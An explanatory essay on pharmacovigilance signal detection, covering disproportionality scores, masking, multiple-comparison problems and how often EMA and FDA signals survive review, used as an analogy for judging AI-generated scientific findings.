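# What pharmacovigilance signal detection teaches about overseeing machine-found discoveries

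## How drug regulators came to rely on patterns no one can see

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Patients, clinicians and drug companies report medical problems in people taking a medicine, and regulators search those reports for harms that were unknown when the medicine was approved. Since the late 1990s, the search has usually begun with an algorithm that counts how often each drug and each medical problem are reported together and flags the pairs that appear more often than expected. People then decide which of those pairs are likely to reflect real harms. Specialists call this process signal detection, and it is one of the longest-running cases of people judging scientific claims generated by a machine.

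### Why trials miss rare harms

Regulators need the reports because trials before approval can miss harms. As Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, trials are too small to detect very rare reactions and often exclude vulnerable patients. Trials are also short, so a harm that takes years to develop may appear only after the drug is in wide use.

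A drug can cause a side effect that never appears in its trial, and the rule of three estimates how common that side effect could be. When none of n patients has the side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. If a company gives a new drug to 3,000 people and none of them develops liver failure, that upper end is about 1 in 1,000.

If a drug harms patients at a true rate p, the chance that one patient is unharmed is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients in a trial are unharmed is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. So if a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there would be no cases in a 3,000-person trial about one time in twenty. If two million people then took the drug, about 2,000 of them would have liver failure.

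The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but with fewer patients the upper limit on the true rate is much higher. If only 150 of the 3,000 were over 75, seeing no cases among them is compatible with a true rate of 1 in 50. The rule also assumes that the investigators would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they observed, and for how long.

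The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. Lowering that limit takes many patients. A company would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-10,000 reaction, and if people also get the illness without the drug, one case would be very weak evidence that the drug caused it.

### From thalidomide to tens of millions of reports

Thalidomide made governments take this gap seriously. Pregnant women took the drug for nausea. In 1961 McBride, an Australian doctor, wrote to *The Lancet* that up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken it had malformations, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. At about the same time Lenz, a German doctor, raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, 2018). *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting*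 estimates that the drug caused birth defects in about ten thousand children.

Until then, doctors who suspected a drug of causing harm mostly wrote to a journal. In 1964 Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting suspected harm, and in 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international monitoring programme with ten member countries. These schemes collect spontaneous reports, in which a patient, clinician or company voluntarily reports that a medicine may have harmed one person.

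McBride could see the effect because a jump from 1.5% to 20% is visible within one doctor's practice. But if a reaction affects one patient in 10,000 and each doctor has 50 patients on the drug, there will be about one case for every 200 doctors. The doctor who sees that case has no particular reason to blame the drug for a single odd illness. Pooling reports is the only way to bring such cases together.

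The pools now hold tens of millions of reports each. VigiBase, the WHO's database, held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to an updated version of the paper by Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the database. EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, holds 31.2 million reports about nearly 17.9 million cases and took in almost 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began folding its database, the Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), into a single platform for all the products it regulates. The new dashboard showed 32,815,201 FAERS reports on the day it opened, according to Lakhan's *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*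 (2026).

These totals deserve some suspicion. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted only 26.3 million reports in FAERS at the end of 2025, ten weeks before Lakhan looked. Follow-up versions of the same case probably explain part of the difference. Removing duplicates reduced their count to 20.3 million, and about 11.1 million of those reports were also in VigiBase. A pattern that appears in both databases may well come from the same patients.

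### Why regulators brought in algorithms

By the late 1990s, people could no longer search the WHO database by reading it. It held nearly two million reports and gained about 35,000 more each quarter, or over 500 every working day. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and colleagues, 1998) called the expert panel's task of finding new drug harms in these reports "daunting". The panel had to find combinations of drugs and medical events, which faster reading alone would not have made possible. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 medical event terms across the four databases they compared, which makes over 200 million possible pairs. Most of those pairs never occur, but the ones that do are still too many for anyone to tally as they read.

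Despite its name, the method that Bate and colleagues built is closer to careful counting than to a present-day neural network. It compares how often a drug and an event appear together with how often they would if the two were unrelated. They first tested it on old reports, where it gave an early signal of the link between captopril, a blood-pressure drug, and coughing. It did not flag the heart drug digoxin for acne or rash, where the drug and the events are all common enough to appear together by chance.

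Then they ran it on a routine quarterly update, and it flagged 1,004 drug-event pairs. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious events, and 53 of the 307 involved new drugs. Twelve of the 53 were missing from two standard drug reference works and from a newsletter that tracks reported reactions. These twelve were the interesting ones, but nobody had tested them yet.

The WHO programme has used the method routinely since 1998. *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) names two harms that the method flagged in advance and that doctors now accept: glaucoma from the epilepsy drug topiramate, and withdrawal symptoms in newborns whose mothers took a common class of antidepressants. These cases are evidence that a machine can detect harms early, but only weak evidence of how often it does, since a paper on a method will naturally name its successes.

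Other agencies and drug companies adopted similar methods. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes these early algorithms as the first real-world use of AI in drug safety, though a "simple, narrow, and rule-based" one. Specialists used the algorithms for triage, to decide where to look, and made the judgments themselves.

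### Events, reactions, alerts and signals

Two distinctions matter for everything that follows, and people in the field blur both of them.

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to someone who has taken a medicine. An adverse reaction is a harm that the medicine caused; EU law defines it as a response to a medicine that is "noxious and unintended". If a man has a heart attack a week after starting an antacid, that is an event, but it is a reaction only if the antacid helped cause it. The databases contain events that somebody suspected were reactions. FDA warns users of its dashboard that nobody has verified the reports, that the illness under treatment or another drug may have caused the event, and that the reports cannot show how common a harm is. They cannot show this because nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble, or had trouble and did not report it.

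An alert is a drug-event pair whose statistic has crossed a set threshold but which no person has yet judged. Panajotovikj and Mestres, for instance, counted a pair when it had at least five reports and a reporting ratio too high for chance to explain easily. A signal is a possible new harm that people have looked at and judged worth investigating, though it is still a hypothesis. Much of the literature uses "signal" for both (Panajotovikj and Mestres call their pairs "signals of disproportionate reporting"), so readers can easily mistake the output of a calculation for a person's judgment.

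During 2025 EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, which they had found by screening EudraVigilance and other sources such as the scientific literature. The EU's drug-safety committee took up 60 signals that year, of which 27 came from member states and only about 33 came through EMA's own review. EMA calls all 60 "confirmed", which in EU procedure means that a designated reviewer agreed the matter deserved the committee's attention, not that the drug causes the harm.

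In the process CIOMS sets out, an algorithm first raises alerts. Staff check them against what they already know about the drug and the disease, then rank those that remain by likely impact. They evaluate each signal using the case reports, trial data, published research and sometimes new studies. If the evidence supports the concern, the regulator acts, for example by changing the label or writing to doctors. If the evidence refutes the signal, the regulator closes it, and if the evidence is unclear, the regulator keeps monitoring it.

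### The problem that drug safety shares with AI

Even the best eye doctor who examines a glaucoma patient taking topiramate can see the glaucoma but not a reporting ratio, because the ratio is a property of millions of reports taken together. A reviewer also cannot send the same people through the same years without the drug to see who stays well.

A reviewer can redo the arithmetic. Bate and colleagues rightly listed being "transparent for easy checking" among their method's virtues. But repeating the calculation on the same reports will produce the same excess without showing whether it came from the drug, from the disease the drug treats or from publicity that made people report more.

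AI systems now also draw scientific claims from datasets no one could read, searches no one could retrace, or reasoning a reviewer cannot follow or repeat. In one case that CIOMS describes, machine learning helped estimate what share of patients carried a genetic variant linked to drug toxicity by using the symptoms in their side-effect reports, although a person reading those reports would not see the variant in any of them.

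With many AI systems, the reviewer can't check the arithmetic either. CIOMS discusses models whose internal workings are "inscrutable even to technically literate persons". Some tools offer an explanation of how such a model reached its output, but CIOMS cautions that the explanation is a plausible hypothesis, with no guarantee that the model worked that way. Reviewers are therefore unsure how the model found a pattern as well as whether the pattern is real, whereas the 1998 algorithm left only the second question open. Some AI claims avoid this problem. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, for example, but drug safety has no check close to that.

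The two problems are similar enough for the drug-safety record to be useful. For almost three decades, algorithms have flagged possible harms that no doctor had noticed, and people have since judged many of them using later trials, studies of medical records or more years of use. Much of this record is public. FDA posts the potential signals that its staff identify each quarter, and EMA reports every year on what its committee took up. A researcher can go back to an old list of alerts and check which ones were right, how early they came, and what the wrong ones had in common. People have had much less time to check scientific claims from recent AI systems.

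The record has two weaknesses as evidence. Reviewers pursued the alerts that already looked convincing, and most of the alerts that everybody ignored have no verdict, so the alerts with verdicts are not a fair sample. The verdicts can also be circular, because a regulator may add a warning to a drug's label based largely on the same reports that raised the alert. Scoring the algorithm against drug labels then partly tests it against the reports it used.

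## How counting reports produces an alert

The calculation behind an alert is short enough to do by hand. It uses four counts for each pair of a drug and an event, arranged in a two-by-two table. The table below gives an example from an invented database of one million reports.

| | Reports with the event | Reports with other events only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |
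| All other drugs | 3,000 | 996,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 3,012 | 996,988 | 1,000,000 |

### Four scores from one table

The event appears in 12 of the drug's 1,000 reports, or 1.2%, and in 3,000 of the 999,000 reports for other drugs, or 0.3%. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 1.2% divided by 0.3%, or 4.0. Specialists call such an excess "disproportionality."

Both percentages are shares of reports, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug makes the event four times as likely. The score also depends on what else people report about the drug. If 2,000 more patients reported nausea, the PRR would fall to 1.3, although the same 12 people had the event. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that a reporting database contains only people who took some drug. Reports about other drugs therefore have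 to stand in for people who took none.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds are 12 to 988 for the drug and 3,000 to 996,000 for the others, so the ROR is (12 × 996,000) / (988 × 3,000) = 4.03. This is close to the PRR because odds and shares are nearly equal when an event is rare.

The ROR usually comes with a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the ROR's logarithm is √(1/12 + 1/988 + 1/3,000 + 1/996,000), or 0.29. Dividing and multiplying 4.03 by e^(1.96 × 0.29) gives an interval of about 2.3 to 7.1. Almost all of the standard error comes from the 1/12, so another million reports about other drugs would barely narrow the interval.

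A third approach compares the number of reports that mention both the drug and the event with the number expected if the two were unrelated. The event appears in 0.3012% of all reports, so we would expect it in 3.01 of the drug's 1,000 reports. It appears in 12, which is 3.98 times as many. The information component (IC), which Bate and colleagues introduced at the WHO programme, is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so an IC of 1 means twice the expected number and an IC of 2 means four times. Analysts now usually add half a report to both the actual and expected counts before dividing, which gives log2(12.5/3.51) = 1.83.

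### Shrinking scores that rest on very few reports

The extra half matters for rare pairs. Suppose a different pair has one report against 0.02 expected. Its raw ratio of 50 looks more alarming than the ratio of 4 for the drug with 12 reports, but one careless reporter could have produced it. With half a report added to each count, the ratio is 1.5/0.52, or 2.9, and the IC is 1.53. The same adjustment lowers the 12-report ratio only from 3.98 to 3.56. Statisticians call this pull towards 1 "shrinkage".

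Adding the half is like starting with a mild belief that drugs and events are unrelated, as if the analyst had already seen half a report where half a report was expected. Tan and colleagues work through a similar case with formal Bayesian statistics, in which there is one report against 0.01 expected and the ratio of observed to expected reports shrinks from 100 to 2.94.

Analysts then allow for the remaining uncertainty. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, uses a common shortcut for the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, known as IC025:

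IC025 = IC − 3.3/√(observed + 0.5) − 2/(observed + 0.5)^1.5

This comes to 0.85 for the 12 reports and −2.3 for the single report. An IC025 above 0 raises an alert, so only the 12 reports raise one. Even with shrinkage, as few as three reports would raise an alert if 0.02 were expected.

The fourth score, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), comes from a method called the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker (MGPS). MGPS derives its starting belief from the database itself, using the whole table of drugs and events to estimate how the true ratios are spread, typically as a large group of pairs near 1 and a small group well above 1. It then estimates which group each pair probably belongs to.

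Suppose, for simplicity, that 95% of pairs have a true ratio of exactly 1 and 5% have a true ratio of 4. One report when 0.02 are expected is nearly four times as likely with a true ratio of 4 as with a ratio of 1, which raises the chance that the pair's true ratio is 4 from 5% to 17%. Twelve reports when 3.01 are expected are about 2,000 times as likely, which raises that chance above 99%. The score is the geometric mean of the possible ratios, weighted by these chances, which is 1.3 for the single report and 3.9 for the twelve. The real method uses two smooth curves instead of two fixed values. It also produces a lower limit, EB05, which the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding.

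The usual thresholds are conventions:

- **PRR:** at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. The example's chi-squared is 27.
- **ROR:** a lower end above 1, with at least three reports.
- **IC:** an IC025 above 0, which is the standard criterion at the WHO's monitoring centre, according to *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase*.
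- **EBGM:** an EB05 above 2.

*A real-world pharmacovigilance study of mepolizumab* notes that British and Dutch drug-safety agencies, the WHO and the FDA all use methods from this family. PROTECT, a European research consortium, found that for a given threshold an agency can choose its statistic mainly for ease of use, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*. The choice of threshold matters more, because a lower one finds harms earlier but gives staff more alerts to read.

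### How one drug can hide another

All four scores depend on the rest of the database. Suppose another drug becomes notorious for the same event, and 9,000 new reports name both. The event now appears in 12,000 of 1,008,000 reports for other drugs, or 1.19%. It still appears in 12 of the original drug's 1,000 reports, or 1.2%. The original drug's PRR drops from 4.0 to 1.0 and its IC from 1.83 to about zero, so the alert disappears although nothing about the drug has changed.

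Masking, or competition bias, occurs when one drug's reports of an event inflate the expected count for another drug and hide its alert. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, describe a typical case, in which a newer drug with a stronger link to an event hides the alert for an older, similar drug. An analyst can undo the effect by removing the masking drug's reports and recalculating, but somebody has to suspect masking first. Running a second algorithm won't help, because the masking drug inflates the expected count in all of them.

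### Why agreement among four algorithms is weak evidence

Many recent papers calculate all four scores and keep only the pairs that pass every threshold. In *Real-world safety profile of givinostat*, a study of a muscular dystrophy drug, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write that they combined the methods to "robustly minimize the false-positive rate". Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason in *Oritavancin safety*, a study of an antibiotic. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* calls a pair that passes all four thresholds a "high-confidence signal".

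Agreement among the four methods is weak support for a signal because they all use the same four counts. The true EBGM adds only a starting belief taken from the same database. If a duplicate report or a burst of publicity inflates the count of 12, it inflates every score.

In practice, the PRR and the ROR flag nearly the same pairs. *Traditional Chinese medicine pharmacovigilance in signal detection* applied several methods to one set of Chinese reports. The PRR flagged 18,780 pairs and the ROR 18,568, and their yes-or-no results had a correlation of 0.99. The IC flagged only 7,196. Even so, *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists* keeps a pair only when the PRR and the ROR agree, as though each were a check on the other.

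The invented example shows the effect of the all-four rule. If the drug stays at 1,000 reports and the rest of the table stays roughly the same, we can compare how many reports of the event each method needs to raise an alert. The last column gives an estimate of how many unrelated pairs out of 100,000 would reach that number by chance if each had 3.01 expected reports.

| Score | Fewest reports that raise an alert | Chance alerts per 100,000 unrelated pairs |
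|---|---|---|
| PRR | 7 | about 3,400 |
| ROR | 7 | about 3,400 |
| IC | 8 | about 1,200 |
| "EBGM", as several papers print it | 11 | about 30 |
| All four together | 11 | about 30 |

The last two rows are identical. Requiring all four methods to agree produces far fewer chance alerts than using the ROR alone, so these papers are right that the rule reduces false positives. But an analyst who used only the strictest threshold would get the same list. The rule also misses more real effects. If the drug really tripled the reporting of the event, the ROR would detect it about 80% of the time and the all-four rule about 30% of the time. *Real-world safety of Symdeko*, a study of a cystic fibrosis drug, uses the opposite rule and accepts a pair that passes any one method, which in this example means using the most lenient threshold.

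There is a further problem with the fourth score. Zhong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications*, print this formula for the EBGM, where a, b, c and d are the four counts in the table, read left to right and top to bottom:

a(a + b + c + d) / ((a + b)(a + c))

This is the observed count divided by the expected count. It uses no starting belief, no shrinkage, and no data beyond the two-by-two table. Xu and colleagues give the same formula but call the method Bayesian.

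Xie and colleagues publish all four counts for each pair, so anyone can redo their arithmetic. For itching, they have 206 reports where 20.52 would be expected, a ratio of 10.04. Their PRR is 10.05 and their "EBGM" is 10.04. Their IC is 3.33, the base-2 logarithm of 10.04, so neither the "EBGM" nor the IC includes any shrinkage. Shrinkage would change the itching result very little, because it is based on 206 reports, but it would greatly reduce the result for infusion-related hypersensitivity, where three reports against 0.034 expected give a printed "EBGM" of 88.5. Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts would lower that to 6.6.

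Xu and colleagues report, in the same row, an "EBGM" of 76.29 and an IC of 2.70 for a type of anaemia with three reports. The IC corresponds to a ratio of about 6.5. Both are supposed to be cautious Bayesian estimates of the same excess, but they differ nearly twelvefold because only the IC includes any shrinkage.

With the formula printed this way, any pair with at least three reports that passes the "EBGM" threshold also passes the usual ROR and PRR thresholds, so those two tests are redundant. The four-algorithm check therefore relies on at most two algorithms, and both use the same counts.

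### What searching very many pairs does to chance findings

If a drug and an event are unrelated and the expected count is 3.01, the chance of seeing 12 or more reports is about 1 in 13,500. An analyst who had looked at only that pair would have good reason to think the excess was not luck. But if the analyst had searched 100,000 such pairs, about seven would have 12 or more reports by luck alone. Real pairs have many different expected counts, so seven is only a rough guide. Real searches can also be much larger, since the big databases allow over 200 million possible pairs.

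Simple shrinkage does not correct for the number of pairs examined. The IC of the 12-report pair is 1.83 whether the analyst examined one pair or a million. Tan and colleagues warn that the PRR and the ROR can inflate the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are false, because they treat each pair separately. They add that the IC may also fail to control this rate.

Empirical Bayes does better here because it estimates from the whole table how rare real links are. In the simplified version above, 5% of pairs had a true ratio of 4. If only one pair in 10,000 did, the same 12 reports would give the pair a 17% chance of being in the high group, and its score would fall from 3.9 to 1.3. The "EBGM" that is only observed divided by expected lacks this protection.

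Another solution is to compare the highest score in a search with the highest scores from searches in which there was nothing to find. The likelihood ratio test that Tan and colleagues describe does this for each drug, scoring every event and taking the highest score. A computer then generates many artificial datasets with the same totals but no real links, and records the highest score in each. The real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all of the artificial ones. In simulations by Ding, Markatou and Ball (*An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance*, 2020), this test outperformed the usual methods in almost every experiment. However, simulated reports are tidier than real ones, and the test only addresses results that arise by chance.

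Some papers use a simpler correction. *Real world pharmacovigilance assessment of drug related perinatal depression risks* applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* applies a looser one that limits the false discovery rate. The first paper also requires a pair to pass all four algorithms, but only the correction accounts for the number of tests.

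In the invented example, an analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a chance alert needs 7 reports to raise an alert when testing one pair. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises to 14 reports for a search of 10,000 similar pairs and 17 for a search of a million, so searching a hundred times as many pairs adds only three reports. But if the drug really tripled reporting, the pair would reach 7 reports about 80% of the time and 17 reports about 1% of the time.

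Because of that loss, drug safety analysts can reasonably leave their first screen uncorrected. Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015) asked about this in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?* The answer depends on what happens after the alert. A false alert takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed harm may injure patients for years. A low threshold therefore makes sense if people are going to examine the alerts, but much less sense if the analyst publishes them all as findings.

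### The "Phantom Evidence" argument about AI

A drug-safety reviewer at least knows that a search took place and roughly how big the database was, but someone reviewing results from an AI system that generates and tests hypotheses may see only the best one. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that this will lead people to believe far too much.

They start from the likelihood ratio, a standard measure of evidence:

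chance of a convincing result if the claim is true / chance of a convincing result if the claim is false

If false claims look convincing almost as often as true ones do, a convincing result is almost no evidence that a claim is true. One example is AI systems that reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan. If a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, so realism barely helps distinguish them. If the test is instead to pick the right picture out of 100, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90.

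Searching increases the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a false claim looks convincing. If one attempt on a false claim looks convincing with probability γ, the best of m independent attempts looks convincing with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^m. Kamitani and Shirakawa use γ = 1/50 and m = 20, which gives 33%. If a true claim looks convincing 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 45 for a single attempt and 2.7 for the best of twenty. A reviewer who thought the claim had a 10% chance of being true should move to 83% in the first case and only 23% in the second, even though the reported result could be the same. After about 35 attempts at the same γ, a false claim is more likely than not to produce a convincing result.

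The arithmetic is correct but old, as the authors acknowledge. The same calculation produces seven striking coincidences in 100,000 pairs. The paper adds the claim that AI makes m enormous at almost no cost, but it does not measure this. The values of 1/50 and 20 are illustrations, nobody knows γ for most AI systems in most fields, and the brain-scan example comes from the authors' own earlier work, as they disclose. The paper therefore gives a good reason to ask about the search, but it does not estimate how many AI findings are false.

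The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts overlap. An AI system that tries 1,000 small variations of one analysis has searched much less than one that tries 1,000 unrelated ideas, so the raw count would overstate the problem. Overlapping results also provide less support than their number suggests. For n results with correlation ρ, Kamitani and Shirakawa give an effective number of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand results count as about ten independent ones. If their formula is applied loosely to the PRR and the ROR, which have a correlation of 0.99, the two count as about 1.01 independent tests.

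Something similar happens with lists of alerts. Xie and colleagues found 48 alerts for oritavancin, but their 1,088 reports contain 3,272 mentions of events, about three per report. One patient who had itching, flushing and hives during one infusion could contribute to three alerts, so the 48 alerts are not 48 separate discoveries.

A harder objection is that a wide search should not weaken the evidence for a claim that somebody already had reason to suspect. If a drug's close chemical relative damages the liver, 12 reports of liver damage are equally strong evidence whether or not a computer also checked a million other pairs. Kamitani and Shirakawa largely accommodate this objection. They describe two correct ways to account for a search: ask how likely it was that any of the m claims would look convincing, or give each claim a smaller prior probability. Doing both would correct for the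 search twice. The second method keeps a high prior for a claim with good independent support and greatly lowers the prior for claims that nobody would have considered without the machine, which are the claims reviewers most need help with.

The argument has exceptions. A formal proof checked by a reliable computer program is equally good whether it was found on the first attempt or the millionth, provided the formal statement means what people think it means. Testing on new data also reduces the problem. If a search of a million pairs produces 500 alerts and analysts test each one once on data the search didn't use, they have to allow for 500 comparisons, not a million.

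### What a reviewer needs to know about the search

A reviewer needs to know how many hypotheses the system tried, including the ones it dropped, and how it chose the one it reported. In drug safety, this includes the drugs, event terms, subgroups, date ranges, comparison drugs and thresholds that the analyst tried. Published papers often leave this out. Over 75% omit details needed to repeat the analysis, such as the threshold or the comparison group, according to Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. They also note that analysts rarely write down their plan in advance, so a reader can't tell whether a result was predicted or was the best of many attempts.

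For an AI system, the count would also include discarded prompts, models and versions of the data. Overlapping attempts can be counted in more than one way, so Kamitani and Shirakawa ask for a record of what the system ran, along with the selection rule, and would treat any total as a minimum. They also recognize that researchers might resist, because an author who reports 10,000 attempts may fare worse in review than one who made as many but didn't report them.

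A rough count of the tests is enough. By their calculation, the best of 10,000 tests with nothing to find will typically sit about 3.7 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.8. A reviewer who misjudges the number of tests by a factor of 100 therefore misjudges the required strength of evidence by roughly one standard deviation, while a reviewer who wrongly assumes there was only one test can be off by nearly five.

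If the developers can't give even a rough total, they can rerun the entire search on scrambled data, for example with the drug names shuffled among the reports, and publish the best result. If that result is as striking as the original, the original is very weak evidence. Beating the scrambled searches rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the drug is harmful. The link between a drug and the illness it treats can produce a large excess of reports even when the drug is harmless, and shuffling breaks that link too.

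## Measuring how often alerts are right

Even a good search method can produce mostly false alerts. Nearly all the drug-event pairs in a wide search are unrelated, so a small error rate among them can produce more false alerts than there are real harms.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

In an invented example, a hospital group lets an AI system search its health records for effects of drugs on diseases. The records are closed, so nobody outside the group can rerun the search. The system examines 20,000 drug-disease pairs. In 100 of them the drug really does affect the disease, but nobody knows which ones or how many there are. The system reports 657 findings.

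| | Real effect | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 60 | 597 | 657 |
| Not reported | 40 | 19,303 | 19,343 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The system's sensitivity, the share of real effects that it reports, is 60% (60 out of 100). Its false-alarm rate, the share of unrelated pairs that it reports, is 3% (597 out of 19,900). Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its findings that are real, is 9% (60 out of 657). Drug-safety papers often call PPV "precision".

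In the invented system, 91% of the findings are wrong, though its 3% false-alarm rate is easily misread as meaning that 97% are right. Overall accuracy, the share of all pairs that a method classifies correctly, is even more misleading. The invented system classifies 96.8% of the pairs correctly, but a program that never reported anything would classify 99.5% correctly. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France*, which compared alerts from patient forums with alerts from VigiBase, uses overall accuracy alongside the other measures.

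The same result follows from odds. Before the search, the odds that a pair is real are 100 to 19,900, or 1 to 199. The system reports real effects at 20 times the rate of unrelated pairs (60% against 3%), so a report multiplies the odds by 20. That makes them 20 to 199, which is a 9% chance. The factor of 20 is the likelihood ratio that Kamitani and Shirakawa use. It is respectable, but the chance is still low because the starting odds are very poor.

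Better sensitivity would hardly help. A system that caught all 100 real effects at the same false-alarm rate would have a PPV of 14%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.3% would raise the PPV to 50%. Searching where real effects are more common would also help. If 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs were real, the original system would have a PPV of 51%.

A reviewer can't do this calculation for a real search, because nobody knows how many real effects there are to find. Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the same search on negative controls, which are pairs known to have no causal link, but they would still have to guess the starting odds. A direct way to measure the PPV is to draw findings at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If 5 out of 50 turn out to be real, the PPV is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%. Drug regulators instead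 investigate the alerts that look most important, so there is only indirect evidence of how often alerts are right.

### How many potential signals survive review in Europe

According to the European Medicines Agency's *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2025), EMA staff reviewed 1,254 potential signals in detail in 2024, and the EU's drug-safety committee assessed 71. EMA had validated 39 of those 71, or 3.1% of the signals it reviewed. Dividing all 71 by 1,254 would give 5.7%, which is too high because member states had validated the other 32 through their own monitoring. In 2025, EMA validated 33 out of 1,201, or 2.7%.

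EMA also publishes what happened to the rest:

| Potential signals that EMA reviewed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 953 (76.0%) | 894 (74.4%) |
| Kept under monitoring | 83 (6.6%) | 99 (8.2%) |
| Review still under way | 179 (14.3%) | 175 (14.6%) |
| Reached the committee | 39 (3.1%) | 33 (2.7%) |

The 3% in the last row is not a PPV, because a reviewer can close a pair when the drug's label already lists the harm. In that case the algorithm was right but had found nothing new. Staff had also screened the statistical reports before pairs entered the starting list, and in 2025 about a third of the pairs came from other sources, mainly the scientific literature. The share of raw alerts that reach the committee must therefore be lower than 3%, perhaps much lower.

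Of the 60 signals that the committee assessed in 2025, 26 led to changes in the official product information and 12 led only to continued routine monitoring. One led to a formal review of a chikungunya vaccine, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. In 2024, 32 signals led to changes, 14 led to routine monitoring, and 25 were still open. Among signals that ended in either a change or routine monitoring, about 70% ended in a change in each year.

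Drug companies had a much lower success rate when they searched the same database. Under a pilot that began in February 2018, the EU required companies to monitor EudraVigilance for certain drugs. By December 2025 they had sent regulators 61 standalone notifications of possible signals. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The companies may have raised other concerns in their routine safety reports, so these figures are not a full measure of their work. The EU has now dropped the requirement to send these notifications.

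### What happened to 603 FDA signals

The American record looks far better at first. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (*BMJ*, 2022), Dhodapkar, Ross and colleagues at Yale followed 603 potential signals that FDA had identified from FAERS and made public between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, FDA had resolved 413 of them. Of those, 322 (78%) led to regulatory action, nearly always including a change to the drug's label, and 91 led to none.

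FDA's 78% and EMA's 3% are compatible because they come from different stages. FDA staff post a potential signal only after judging it worth evaluating, which removes most of the weak candidates. The 78% is closer to the European figure of about 70% for signals that the committee had settled.

A label change also doesn't prove that the drug causes the harm. A regulator may reasonably add a warning about a serious harm it considers only fairly likely, since a warning is less drastic than withdrawing the drug. The Yale researchers concluded that FDA has a "low evidentiary threshold" for adding harms to labels, as HCPLive reported. The 78% is therefore the share of signals that FDA found convincing enough to act on. The share that were real could be lower, or it could be higher if FDA closed some real signals for lack of evidence.

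Dhodapkar and colleagues looked more closely at 82 signals from 2014 and 2015 to see whether independent evidence agreed with FDA. FDA had resolved 76 of them. The researchers found relevant publications for 57, but published research corroborated FDA's action for only 17 of those (30%). Sentinel, FDA's system for studying drug safety in insurance claims and health records, had public assessments relevant to four of the signals, and none corroborated FDA's action.

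A study counted as corroboration only if it found a statistically significant link between the drug and the harm in the same direction as FDA's concern, according to *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022). Case reports, which made up 70% of the 1,712 publications, did not count because they cannot show whether a harm is more common with the drug than without it. Published research did not support FDA's action on the other 40 signals, but it did not necessarily contradict it either, since some of those signals may have had only case reports.

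Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that either FDA acts on evidence it does not publish, or it may need to evaluate signals more thoroughly. The first explanation is plausible, since FDA staff can see the full details of each report, trial data that companies have submitted, and the decisions of foreign regulators. But outsiders can't check this explanation. Ross told Schneider that FDA documented evidence beyond case reports for few of the actions.

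If the first reading is right, FDA's signals may be correct far more often than 17 out of 57 suggests, and if the second is right, some of its warnings are probably wrong. The study can't show which reading is right. The researchers also accept that nobody is likely to run a controlled study of a very rare reaction, so some true signals will never have the kind of published support they looked for.

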